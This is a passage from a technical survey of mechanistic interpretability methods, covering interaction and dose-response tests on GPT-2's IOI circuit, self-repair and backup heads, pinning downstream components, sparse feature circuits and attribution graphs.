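If the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit depend on the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, as claimed, then ablating a head in one group should reduce the effect of ablating a head in the other. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, as an AND structure predicts. The strongest was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. These results support the dependence but not its direction, because the cross-interaction of A with B is the same as that of B with A. Establishing the direction requires a freezing test or path patching.

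The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small (numbered from zero, like the heads) show both patterns on Greater-Than. Ablating MLP 1 alone reduces performance by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone reduces it by 0.517. Ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. MLP 0 has negative cross-interactions with each of the next three layers, as expected if they rely on its output. Earlier work had described these layers as mostly a chain, and the overlap between MLP 1 and MLP 2 appears only when they are ablated together.

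The sign of a cross-interaction is harder to interpret when a component does harm. Negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 depend on all four S-inhibition heads, but their cross-interactions with those heads are positive, which might suggest an OR structure. For example, removing 8.6 changes the noising effect of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. This halves the harm, but the cross-interaction is positive because −0.62 is greater than −1.25. Reporting a component's effect before and after removing its partner avoids this ambiguity.

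Researchers also use "redundancy" for opposite results. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two related features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects. For eight groups of three, the average was 59%, and ablating the third feature after the other two usually added little. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the features duplicate one another and that the model has no logical gates that require several of them at once.

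The second conclusion doesn't follow from the ablations. In the AND row of the table above, ablating both components together causes a loss of 2, while the losses from ablating each one separately add up to 4, so the ratio is 0.5. An AND gate would therefore produce a ratio below 1, but so could overlapping effects that level off downstream. Features that could substitute for each other would tend to give ratios above 1, as in the OR row. The near absence of such ratios is evidence against backups among the features tested.

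The IOI backup heads are the best-known candidates for an OR structure, but some of them don't behave like one. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and write much as the name movers do, and all four have negative INT. If they compensated for the name movers, ablating the three name movers should increase the effects of these four heads. The effect of 10.6 grows by 0.10, but the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly grow. Their cross-interactions with the name mover group are at most 0.02 in magnitude.

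The noising effect increases most in heads that don't resemble name movers. It rises from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2, and from −0.36 (harming the answer) to +0.24 (supporting it) for head 11.2. Negative INT alone is therefore poor evidence that a head backs up a particular group.

This doesn't quite contradict the original account of the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct effect on the logit difference after mean-ablating the name movers, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects with resample ablation. A head can directly add more to the correct name's logit while other components cancel the gain. Still, anyone who calls a head a backup needs to specify what it backs up and on which measure.

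### Pinning downstream components

One response to hidden backups is to stop them from reacting. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so comparing the two outcomes suggests that her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw does make a difference, because the bottle would not have broken without it.

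To prevent compensation from masking the effect of patching a set of components, the experimenter also pins some of the components downstream, holding them at their values on the starting prompt. This is the same operation as freezing a mediator, but with a different aim. In the IOI circuit, the noising effect without pinning was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backup heads. With pinning, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, so the order reversed.

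Pinning can also remove part of the effect under study. S-inhibition head 8.6 is supposed to work through the name movers, so pinning them would hide most of what it does. Since the right components to pin are rarely known in advance, *Slaying the Hydra* averages the score over many choices of patched set and pinned set. Trying every combination would take far too many runs, so the paper introduces a learning method, JuntaLearner.

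JuntaLearner gives each attention head an adjustable score. At every step it draws random sets of heads, favouring those with higher scores, and patches each set in a separate run. It can hold none, half or all of the heads downstream of the set fixed, while the rest recompute normally. It then raises the scores of heads whose inclusion increases the loss. The sets shrink during training, going from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. This way, large sets can first reveal joint effects, and smaller ones can then separate the effects of individual heads. One training run ranks all the heads, and the researcher can form a circuit of any size from the top of the ranking.

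The paper evaluates circuits with a measure of necessity called kill,

kill = (loss from patching the circuit) / (loss from patching every candidate head)

A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every head. It can exceed 1. Using the IOI figures above, the 26-head circuit would score 4.75 / 3.68, or 1.29. The measure of specificity, called net, subtracts the damage that the same circuit's removal does to other tasks:

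net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

If removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.8 on IOI and of 0.5, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks, the average damage to those four tasks is 0.15 and the net is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The −0.2 is an improvement and counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the damage to the other tasks.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight. The table shows the means over the 15 combinations of model and task. EAP is a fast gradient approximation to patching, and MAttr is a recent method that learns which components to keep while patching all the others.

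| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely ahead of exact patching of single heads on average, although its worst specificity result is better. Its larger lead in the top row comes partly from using the best-scoring settings from a search of 24 to 76 configurations for each combination. MAttr does relatively well on faithfulness because it trains by patching everything outside the circuit, and faithfulness measures the effect of that same patching. JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, the effect of which is measured by kill.

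Pinning helped less than the reversal in the IOI circuit might suggest. The three single settings in the second row use no pinning. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen it improved specificity but reduced kill and faithfulness. Training on groups helped more consistently. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them improved every measure on all three models compared with training on one head at a time. Pinning therefore looks more useful for testing a suspected backup than for finding circuits in general.

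Which method is faster depends on the size of the model. Exact patching needs a run for every head on every prompt pair, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of training steps regardless of the number of heads. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes on Llama, while exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, exact patching took seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

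### Choosing a group

Components that interact strongly with each other may score near zero when tested alone, so the top ten heads from a single-component ranking are a poor choice of group. A circuit claim usually suggests better groups, either all the heads with one proposed role or all the heads on one proposed route. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose whole paths through GPT-2 small, keeping those that belong to the circuit for the original text but not to the circuits for two altered texts that lack the skill being studied. When they removed the 466 paths for repeating a sequence, the model failed to produce its original token on almost every sample. Removing 500 random paths had a much smaller effect.

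When no hypothesis identifies the backups, the experimenter can look for components whose effect grows after the suspected main group has gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each head by

growth = (size of its effect with the main group removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

The size of a head's effect here is how far ablating it moves the model's whole output distribution. Removing the main group changes the head's effect, and that change combines every interaction between the head and the members of the group. With three name movers removed, these are three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Scoring a candidate head still takes only two ablations, one with the main group present and one without it.

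In experiments on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The top of the ranking still contained many heads that aren't documented backups (average precision was 0.56). Across four kinds of mechanism, growth agreed only weakly with a separate measure of how much each head compensates (mean rank correlation was 0.12). Growth can therefore help find candidates for a group test, but it can't replace the test.

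The experimenter should patch all members of a group in the same run, even if they're in different layers, so that each later member keeps its assigned value instead of responding to the earlier ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for sets of heads, both ablating them and replacing their outputs with averages from contrasting prompts. The paper cautions that even if replacing the group restores the behaviour, the group isn't necessarily sufficient by itself, because the rest of the model was still running.

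Group ablations also need controls, because removing many components at once does a lot of general damage. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), ablating a selected set of heads cut accuracy on step-by-step problems from 65.63% to zero, while ablating a random set cut it to 37.50%. A stricter control ran the same selection procedure with random activations, and ablating the heads it chose cut accuracy to 12.50%. Most of the loss is therefore weak evidence that the selected heads carry the reasoning.

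### Dosing a group at a fixed total

Removing a random set of heads can disturb the network much less than removing the name movers, even when the sets are the same size. To control for this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed task performance and shifted the output distribution. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, a backup head grew more than a non-backup head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore grow in response to losing the name movers in particular, not to any disturbance of that strength.

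That design compares different groups at about the same strength. To find out whether the members of one group interact, the experimenter can keep the total dose fixed and vary how the members share it. Let k be the fraction of the way each component moves towards its counterfactual value, and let the two fractions always add up to 1. For the three outcomes used earlier, the losses are

| Dose to u, dose to d | u + d | 2·max(u, d) | 2·min(u, d) |
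|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ¾, ¼ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼, ¾ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the two effects are linear and additive, the loss changes in a straight line from the top row to the bottom row. In an OR structure, the loss is largest when the components share the dose equally, because then neither can fully compensate for the other. In an AND structure, it is largest when one component receives the whole dose.

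A bend isn't proof of interaction, since each component may have a curved response of its own. Suppose that u and d act independently but each has an effect only above a dose of 0.6. An equal split then produces no loss at all, which looks like an AND structure. The remedy is to run each half dose separately as well and calculate

interaction at this dose = loss(½, ½) − loss(½, 0) − loss(0, ½)

This gives 0 for the two independent thresholds, +1 for the OR structure and −1 for the AND structure.

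Moving two components by the same fraction of their contrasts moves them by the same amount only if the contrasts are equally large. Suppose that switching prompts changes one head's output by a length of 10 and another's by 4. Moving the first head by 0.4 of its contrast, the second by its whole contrast, or the two together by 0.2 and 0.5 all give a summed length of 4. The length of their combined change in the residual stream also depends on the directions in which the heads write. With the 0.2 and 0.5 split, the stream changes by only 2.8 if the heads write at right angles, and the changes cancel if they write in opposite directions. The summed length is simpler to hold fixed, because additive, linear effects then predict a straight line. The combined length is worth reporting too, since later layers take the combined stream as input.

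Most joint interventions give every member the same fraction, so the group's dose is larger than any single member's. Ahmad and colleagues did this with the pairs of neurons that carry much of the true-or-false judgement in three of their models. As expected from a larger intervention, dosing both neurons moved the downstream components further than dosing either alone. At low doses, the effect also exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. The larger dose alone can't explain that excess if the separate responses are linear. Ahmad and colleagues attribute it to the neuron left free in each single test, which still carried part of the signal.

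## Does self-repair switch on, or does it grow with the dose?

Self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one, could work in two ways. A backup component might be idle in the intact model and switch on when the main component fails. Or a later component might always counteract the main one in proportion to its signal. For example, if a head adds 1 to the logit difference and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has switched on.

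A full ablation can reduce performance by the same amount whether self-repair switches on or grows with the dose. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can partially ablate the main component at several intermediate doses and measure what the later component contributes at each one.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance by running 1,209 factual prompts through a model with 7 billion parameters. One was the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The other was the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

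They traced the difference to two responses in later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

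Across prompts, the compensation after full ablation was roughly proportional to the direct effect lost. This doesn't rule out a switch, because the comparison didn't vary the dose on a single prompt. Two toy models from the paper show why that matters. In both, the main component outputs x, which equals the prompt's signal u when the model is intact, and a later component adds f.

| Later component | f when intact (x = u) | f at half strength (x = u/2) | f after removal (x = 0) |
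|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | −u | −u/2 | 0 |
| Switch: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 0 | u | u |

Removing the main component raises f by u in both models, so compensation is exactly proportional to the signal across prompts whether or not there is a switch. The models differ in the later component's contribution in the intact run and at half strength. McGrath and colleagues measured only the intact run. In their measurements, the late MLP layers resemble the erasure model, while the later attention layer could fit either model.

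### Self-repair without a single mechanism

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit.

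Part of the effect required no response from any other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

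Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough guide because the individual ratios were so noisy that they limited them to the range 0–100%.

Small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for some of the rest. Many of these neurons opposed the head's effect in the intact model and did so less after the ablation, as in the erasure model above. The neurons that compensated varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

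One of their side experiments did vary a dose. They added different amounts of a GPT-2 medium head's own output back into its input, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. This is an early sign of a graded response, but the head was reacting to its own output rather than to the loss of another head.

### Dosing one component and measuring another

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the model responds to the main component in a fixed way even before any ablation. They tested this in their true-or-false experiment on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The outcome, called the margin, was the average logit of the right answer's spellings minus that of the wrong answer's. For each model, they kept only the pairs of statements for which it answered both correctly, which left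 478 to 598 pairs.

The upstream component, called the core, was one neuron in Llama and two neurons in each of the other models. Moving the core to its counterfactual value removed 53% to 57% of the total effect. The downstream components were mostly single neurons, plus some directions that attention heads write to. The experiment measures the contribution of one downstream component, r, on a given statement at dose λ as follows.

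1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with the core at the same dose, counted from the partner's own clean value, and record r's activation.
3. Run the original statement again with the core at λ, but overwrite r with the activation from step 2, and record the new margin.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first. The result is E(λ), r's contribution at that dose.

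If the core's activation is 6 on the original statement and 2 on its partner, a dose of +½ sets it to 5 and 3, a dose of 0 sets it to 4 on both, and a dose of −1 swaps the two values. E is positive when r supports the right answer in the altered model and negative when r opposes it. The core gets the same dose in both runs of the original statement, so its own effect on the margin cancels out.

The experiment is nested because it places one counterfactual test inside another. The proposed law is

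E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 0, the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, so "own" is r's contribution from information outside the core. The slope γ is r's response to the core. If γ is positive, r is a relay, and its contribution to the right answer shrinks as the core's signal weakens. If γ is negative, r is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, because r pushes either less against the right answer or more toward it.

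A counterweight can look exactly like an idle backup, as when a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 is compared with one that switches on between λ = +½ and 0.

| λ | +1 (clean) | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E of the counterweight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| E of the switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both contribute nothing in the clean run and 1 after a full swap, so only the intermediate doses can distinguish them. The counterweight responds to the core even in the clean run, but there its response cancels its input from elsewhere.

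### Counterweights and relays in four models

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The slopes come from the straight lines that explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the held-out doses. The strongest counterweight in Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27, contributed −2.9 logits in the clean model and −0.5 when the core had its counterfactual value. It never helped the right answer within the natural range, but its weaker opposition would count as compensation in an ablation study.

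The weights offer some evidence that these responses exist before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions each downstream component reads from. This calculation needs no prompts, and its results correlated with the size of the slope in every model (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82). But they correlated about as strongly with the component's contribution in the clean model, and they don't indicate the slope's sign.

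Rescaling can't explain the measured slopes. It multiplies every direct contribution by a positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign, yet many counterweights switched from opposition to support at larger doses. For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one in each of three models, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. However, they exchanged the core's signal instead of deleting it, and an exchange doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that rescaling matters when researchers delete a component.

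That concession weakens the case for a single explanation. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so no component comes after the heads in the last layer to act as a counterweight. Ablating some of those heads still did less damage than their direct effects predicted, and only rescaling can explain the difference. This result fits the narrower claim that nothing has to switch on, because the scale changes gradually as the head's output shrinks.

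### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for which other researchers had already chosen the task and most of the components. They dosed name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and measured ten heads in the two layers above.

| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ | Result |
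|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Counterweight |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Counterweight |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Counterweight |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Counterweight |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Counterweight |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Counterweight |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Counterweight |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No reliable slope |
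| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No reliable slope |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |

(Head 11.6 isn't among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues originally listed.)

The slope of head 10.7 is more than twice the sum of the other six reliable slopes. McDougall and colleagues showed that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are weakened. Most of the compensation measured here therefore comes from this head suppressing the answer less, not from the backup heads.

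Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 have the steepest slopes, and 10.1's is nearly flat. The label "backup name mover" therefore seems to cover both heads that respond to the name movers and heads that don't.

The count of seven depends on which partner runs supply the replacement activations. The figures above appear to use unaltered partner runs. When Ahmad and colleagues used dosed partner runs, as in the true-or-false experiment, all ten heads passed, but the lines predicted the held-out doses less accurately.

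### A mediator found through a failed prediction

Head 11.10 was an exception. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose went from +1 to −1, and a straight line fit it poorly (R² = 0.413). This can happen when the upstream signal reaches a component by two routes and the effect through one of them is nonlinear.

Ahmad and colleagues suspected head 10.7 because it sits one layer below 11.10, responds strongly to the name movers, and has a visibly curved response of its own. They added 10.7 to the group of heads whose values they set, so it could no longer react freely, and repeated the doses.

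| | 10.7 free | 10.7 clamped |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the straight line | 0.413 | 0.972 |
| Slope of 11.10 | −0.070 | −0.270 |
| p-values at the two held-out doses | 0.070 and 0.041 | 0.837 and 0.459 |

Low p-values here mean that the line missed the new measurements by more than chance would usually allow. With 10.7 clamped, the line fitted the three original doses and also predicted the two new ones. The slopes of the other heads changed much less, to between 0.73 and 1.08 times their earlier values. (The slope of −0.035 in the previous table is half of −0.070, which is what the paper's own formulas predict if the first figure used unaltered partner runs and the second used dosed ones.)

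The dose test showed that a direct, proportional response couldn't fully explain the behavior of 11.10, and the clamp then identified a component responsible for the bend. A single ablation of the name movers would have given only one number for 11.10 and no reason to look for an intermediary.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that 10.7 had been absorbing most of 11.10's response to the name movers. But the new line could instead be 11.10's response to 10.7 itself. If 10.7 moved along the dose scale with the name movers, as adding it to the core implies, then 10.7's output to 11.10 changed in a straight line instead of a curve. Holding 10.7 at its clean value while dosing only the name movers would distinguish these explanations. Clamping another layer-10 head would show whether the improvement is specific to 10.7. Under either explanation, 10.7 is part of the route, but the size of the direct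 connection from the name movers to 11.10 remains uncertain.

### Dosing two core neurons together

In Mistral, at λ = −1 and −3, dosing both core neurons together produced a larger downstream response than the sum of the responses to dosing each alone. By λ = −3, dosing both had also switched neuron 13669 in layer 31 from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Dosing only the weaker core neuron did not do this at any dose.

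Ahmad and colleagues describe the excess over the sum as general, but their figures for Gemma are below the sum. The table gives the average change in contribution (in logits) over the 12 Gemma directions that oppose the answer in the clean model.

| Dose | Layer 28 neuron alone | Layer 33 neuron alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| −3 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

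One possible reason is that the layer 33 neuron reads from the layer 28 neuron. Dosing the earlier neuron would then also change the later one, and the two separate tests would count part of the same effect twice. Freezing the later neuron while dosing the earlier one would test this.

### How strong is the case against a switch?

The two held-out doses can't establish that the response is a straight line, because both lie between doses used in the fit. Joining neighbouring measured doses with straight segments predicted the held-out results with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The responses therefore bend within the natural range, though usually only a little. The fitted lines have separate intercepts for true and false statements. A version with one shared intercept had failed in Mistral, with a held-out R² of −0.41. If that failure prompted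 the switch to separate intercepts, the held-out doses were not a fully independent test.

A more serious gap is that Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape of the response using averages over hundreds of statements. Such an average can look straight even if every statement has its own sharp threshold. Plotting the response for single pairs of statements, or reporting how steeply it changes for each pair, would test whether self-repair switches on more directly than another average would.

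The curves also change shape outside the natural range. Neuron 13033 in Qwen shows this clearly.

| λ | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | −2.95 | −0.63 | 1.70 | 4.02 | 6.34 |
| Measured, average of both kinds of statement | −2.87 | −0.51 | 3.08 | 4.20 | 4.37 |

Beyond −1, this neuron's response steepens before it levels off, so the straight section is the lower part of an S-curve. Ahmad and colleagues call this saturation, which leaves out the steepening. Neuron 13669 in Mistral behaves more like a threshold. Its contribution rises by about 0.5 logits over the whole natural range and by 1.8 between −1 and −3. It is also the only direction with a sizeable effect whose line had no predictive value at the held-out doses. These large doses put the core at values that no ordinary statement produces, so the results there don't refute a law that covers only the natural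 range. They matter for ablation studies, though, because zero ablation can fall well outside that range.

A reliable slope can also be very small. The steepest one in Llama is −0.032, so moving the core fully to its counterfactual value raised that neuron's contribution by about 0.06 logits, while the margin fell by about 2. In Gemma, the steepest counterweight's contribution rose by about 1.3 logits while the margin fell by about 2.6. Counterweights may therefore account for much of the self-repair in one model and little of it in another. Freezing all known counterweights at their clean values while dosing the core would show how much of the compensation depends on them.

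The choice of components also limits the claim. Ahmad and colleagues looked for directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". In Qwen, their scan marked 6,310 directions as related to the answer, but they ran the experiment on only 22. This sample would probably miss a backup that works through an intermediate signal without writing any recognisable word. All the true-or-false measurements also come from one question format and one token position, just after "Answer:". The IOI experiment adds a second task and a set of heads selected by other criteria, but it covers only one circuit in a small model.

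A component that barely responds to small changes in the core but starts to carry the answer when the core fails would support the older view. Its contribution would stay flat at λ = +½, then rise sharply on individual prompts, and clamping the components in between wouldn't straighten the curve. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and acknowledge that their results don't rule it out elsewhere. The best places to look are components whose contribution grows after a group ablation, since a search based on vocabulary could miss them.

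The paper dates from October 2026, so researchers have had little time to respond, and no reply or independent replication seems to have appeared. The evidence so far supports graded responses in most of the components tested. The stronger claim that self-repair in general has one explanation conflicts with the rescaling results and goes beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

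## How are these tests run on features in language models?

A head or a neuron usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so researchers can test thoroughly whether head 8.6 acts through head 9.9 and still not know what information passes between them. Features are easier to interpret. With a circuit made of features, researchers can claim, for example, that a "Texas" feature increases the activation of a "say Austin" feature. But one model can have millions of features, far too many to patch individually, let alone in pairs. Researchers therefore first use the model's gradients or weights to calculate a graph of the links between features, then test some of those links by intervening.

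### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and for Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, so they write each activation as

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's activation, b is a constant and ε is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder missed. Because the sum is exact, they can treat every f and every ε as a component and patch it. A component's importance is its noising effect. If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and its partner is "The teachers", this is how far the model's preference between "is" and "are" moves when the component takes its value from the partner.

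Running one patch per feature would take too long, so they estimate the effects from slopes:

estimated effect = slope × (counterfactual value − clean value)

The slope is the rate at which the outcome changes with the activation, measured at the clean value. One backward pass through the model gives the slope for every component. The estimate is exact only if the dose-response curve is a straight line. Suppose the outcome equals a feature's activation up to 4.5 and then levels off, and a full patch lowers the activation from its clean value of 10 to 0. The slope at 10 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the patch lowers the outcome by 4.5.

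A version that needs more compute averages the slope over ten points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 at five of the ten points (0 to 4) and 0 at the rest, so the estimated loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is close to the true value. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging improved it significantly. They kept the components whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and used a similar approximation for the arrows between them. The arrows in such a graph are therefore estimated from slopes, and only an intervention can show whether the model behaves as estimated.

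"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested each circuit as a whole by replacing the activations outside it with their averages. On subject-verb agreement, about 100 components preserved most of Pythia's performance and about 500 preserved most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to preserve half. The comparison somewhat favours features, because the feature circuits also contained error terms, which are large vectors with no interpretation. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also skipped the first third of each circuit, where features tend to respond to particular words.

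For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues interpreted smaller circuits by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is plural and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the end of the clause and help move that information there. These circuits had 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each preserved only 21% of performance. Preserved performance is also evidence only about which components belong to the circuit. It doesn't show that the clause-end features pass on what the subject features detected.

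The same study suppressed a group of features to change what a classifier relies on. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. A human judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's Pythia circuit irrelevant to profession, and the experimenters set those 55 to zero together. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Zeroing the same number of random features changed neither figure by more than 0.1 points. This is strong evidence that the group carried the gender signal, but the experiment did not test the connections within the group.

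### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, calculate the arrows from the weights instead. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder gave the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly, with less than 80% confidence.)

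To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's error back to the replacement model at every layer, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

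In the corrected copy, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold. The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

arrow = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the input to t is the sum of the arrows that reach it. Suppose that a "Texas" feature gets 6 from a "Dallas" feature and 2 from everything else, and is active only when its input exceeds 3. Multiplying the "Dallas" activation by different factors should then have these effects:

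| Factor applied to "Dallas" | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to "Texas" | 8 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Activation of "Texas" | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The arrows therefore predict a whole dose-response curve, here a straight line that drops to zero at the threshold. This prediction is exact for the corrected copy but a hypothesis for the original model.

Features can also affect one another through chains of arrows. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the arrows' signs, scale the arrows into each target so that their sizes add up to 1, multiply the sizes along each path between two features and sum the results. Suppose that "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies another 10% of that input directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, and three quarters of it runs through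 "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues use these scores to remove unimportant features, which typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has arrows from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same limitation, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing which tokens the name movers attend to. The effects that Marks and colleagues estimate for single components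 don't have this limitation, because their definition lets the whole model respond to the patch.

Fixing the rescaling factors also keeps the graph from showing the share of self-repair that comes from rescaling.

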